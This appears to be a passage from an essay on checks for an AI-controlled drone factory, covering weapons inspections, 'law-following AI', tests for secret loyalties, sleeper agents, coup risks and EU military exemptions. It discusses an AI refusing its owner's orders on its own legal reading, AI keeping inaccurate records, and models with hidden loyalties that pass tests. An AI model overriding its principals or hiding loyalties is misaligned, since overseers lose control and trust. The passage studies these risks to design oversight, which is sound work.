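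The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed system for inspecting factories. Member states declare plants that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit the plants, check the quantities and may take samples. In 2023, the inspectors confirmed that member states had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared.

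The system is weaker at undeclared sites. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a large stockpile, but inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration and later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons again. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever done so, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing and could provoke another in return. An audit of the invented plant would similarly miss a second plant behind a shell company. Motor makers and explosives suppliers could help detect one by reporting large orders from unfamiliar buyers.

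Drones are also harder to inspect than chemicals. A banned nerve agent is evidence of a violation wherever inspectors find it, and it can leave traces for weeks. Attack drones are legal, so inspectors can only check whether there are more of them than the number approved. No army at war would let foreign inspectors count its drones. A more realistic option is a national auditor with a security clearance who reports to parliament instead of the defence ministry, although this gives foreign governments no assurance.

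Stix and colleagues proposed checks on AI that companies use internally, drawing on rules for dangerous germs, chemicals and pesticides. They would have one body supervise decisions to use a system and another monitor it daily, and would share safety information with selected government agencies. They compare these layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the others. A weapons plant could divide oversight the same way, with a board outside the company that sets the cap and an inspection team on site. But if every layer depended on records from the controlling AI, inaccurate records could undermine them all.

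### An AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers could also try to build the check into the AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. It calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". The paper argues that current models can read statutes themselves with some reliability, so developers could build agents to follow a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Legal scholars used to assume that engineers would have to translate a few rules into code.

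Their main concern is the abuse of government power. Fear of prison can deter an official from breaking the law, but an AI henchman has no such fear and would obey the law mainly to keep its boss out of trouble.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who secretly withholds a prisoner's medicine. The prisoner could sue a human warden for damages, but could not sue an AI warden, because the civil rights statute covers only persons. At the drone plant, prosecutors could charge a storekeeper who helped the director steal 500 drones a month, but not an AI that did the same job. This is another reason to have named people sign for each consignment.

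A law-following AI would refuse to record the stolen drones as scrap. But an owner who cannot make the AI obey has lost some control over it. If the AI misread the law, it could hold up drones that soldiers urgently needed. Its developer would also strongly influence which orders it treated as unlawful. That influence would be much like the veto that the Pentagon did not want Anthropic to have.

This objection is strong against an AI that acts on its legal opinion, for instance by locking the director out or cancelling a contract. It is much weaker against an AI that refuses to do the work, tells a named official why and leaves people free to do it themselves. The director could still take the drones, but would need human helpers, who might refuse or tell others. The AI must always obey an order to stop, even if it thinks the order is unlawful, because otherwise its legal error could keep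 the plant running.

Wrong refusals need not cause much disruption. If the AI wrongly refused one lawful release in 1,000, a factory releasing one consignment a day would have one held back about every three years, and a government lawyer could overrule the refusal within hours. The lawyer should not work for the director, who could otherwise override refusals at will.

Leaders who can change the law are a bigger problem. An emergency decree could make the private drone stockpile legal, and an AI that follows the law might then help build it. Constitutional limits would help only if the AI recognised that the decree broke them, or if independent courts could still rule that it did.

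Another problem is proving that the AI follows the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify, before giving AI agents government power, that the agents obey the law even when instructed not to. The plant's owner could test the AI by giving it 300 unlawful orders in a simulation. If it refused them all, the owner could be 95 per cent confident that it would carry out no more than about 1 per cent of similar orders, provided that it behaved the same way outside the test. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines whether such alignment with the law is technically feasible. Anthropic's sleeper agents, which behaved well until a trigger appeared, are one reason to doubt that it is.

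The proposal is at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed it in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) states that individual participants may disagree with many of its ideas.

An AI with a secret loyalty could pass the 300-order test and still serve someone else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who described how AI could help a small group stage a coup, have called for rules to keep such loyalties out of the AI that governments buy. A contract for the plant's AI could require the developer to let independent experts screen its training data. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, this worked better than questioning the finished model. The contract could also require a record of everyone who changed the model, and a different supplier for the army's command system. These rules might delay installation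 by months but would not slow production afterwards. They would fail if the buyer wanted the AI to have a secret loyalty, as a president planning a coup would.

### What European law leaves out

Almost none of these checks are compulsory for a weapons factory. The Senate's proposed fail-safes and records would cover the drones, but probably not the AI that makes them. European law has stricter rules for AI and for machines, but both sets of rules have military exemptions.

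According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private company runs them. If the hypothetical plant were in Europe and made only attack drones, the AI controlling it would almost certainly be exempt. If the same AI also ran a line of delivery drones, its use would no longer be exclusively military. But the exemption applies "where and in so far" as the purpose is military, so the owner might keep the exemption by running a separate copy of the AI for the weapons.

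Recital 24 of the EU AI Act justifies the exemption by citing the special position of defence policy and its place under public international law. That argument is reasonable for weapons, since humanitarian law already governs attacks, but poor for factories, because international law barely regulates who or what decides how many drones a plant makes.

The limits of the exemption are also uncertain. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice, and that other laws may narrow the exemption. If the plant sold drones to a border police force as well as to the army, lawyers could dispute for years whether the exemption applied.

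The European Union's machinery rules exclude weapons and machines specially designed and built for military or police purposes. An ordinary robot arm on the drone line would still come with an emergency stop, because its maker sells the same model to carmakers. A custom machine that loads explosives into drones could fall outside the rules, even though it is the most dangerous machine in the plant. A defence ministry could make up for both exclusions without new legislation by writing the same requirements into its contracts.

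### Which checks would survive a war

Factories would probably drop some of the checks under wartime pressure, although most of them barely reduce production. The requirement for two approvals would delay a shipment if a commander needed it before dawn and nobody could reach the second approver. After this had happened a few times, somebody would propose requiring only one signature.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect competition with foreign rivals to push governments towards AI agents. That competition would also give governments a reason to resist checks on those agents. The need for secrecy would give them another, because every outside auditor is one more person who knows where the plant is and how much it makes.

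Officials would first remove the checks that exist as numbers in a database, since they can raise a production cap or a spending limit in a minute. Audits would be nearly as easy to suspend. Arming keys would last a little longer because removing them requires a different fuse, but an army that found the codes troublesome could order its next fuses without the lock. With two months of locked fuses in stock, the plant would ship its last locked drones two months later.

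Separate control of the explosives would be the hardest check to remove. Ending it would mean moving tonnes of charges, finding new guards and taking authority from a service that would resist. The plant's owner also benefits from keeping the charges elsewhere, because an explosion in the assembly hall would destroy the robots. Physical stops are also durable, since they cost almost nothing when unused and software updates do not change their wiring. The army would probably defend its own command system too, because generals would not want a factory to direct their troops' weapons.

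A leader who wanted the drones for a coup would remove checks for a different reason and would start with the strongest. A president could decree that one loyal general run both the explosives service and the plant. The law could make this harder by putting the explosives count under an auditor whom only parliament can dismiss. The president might ignore parliament, but would then have to give the guards at the explosives store an openly illegal order.

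Legislators could also decide in advance how a check may lapse. In a declared emergency, the European Union's machinery regulation lets a country authorise certain machines without the usual examination by an outside body. The maker must still show by another method that the machine meets every safety requirement. The country must tell the other members at once, and the authorisation ends no later than the emergency does. A similar law for weapons plants could let one person approve consignments alone for 30 days, require a second person to review them afterwards, and exclude the explosives count and the emergency stop from any waiver. Parliament could renew the 30 days repeatedly in a long war, but only by a public vote each time.
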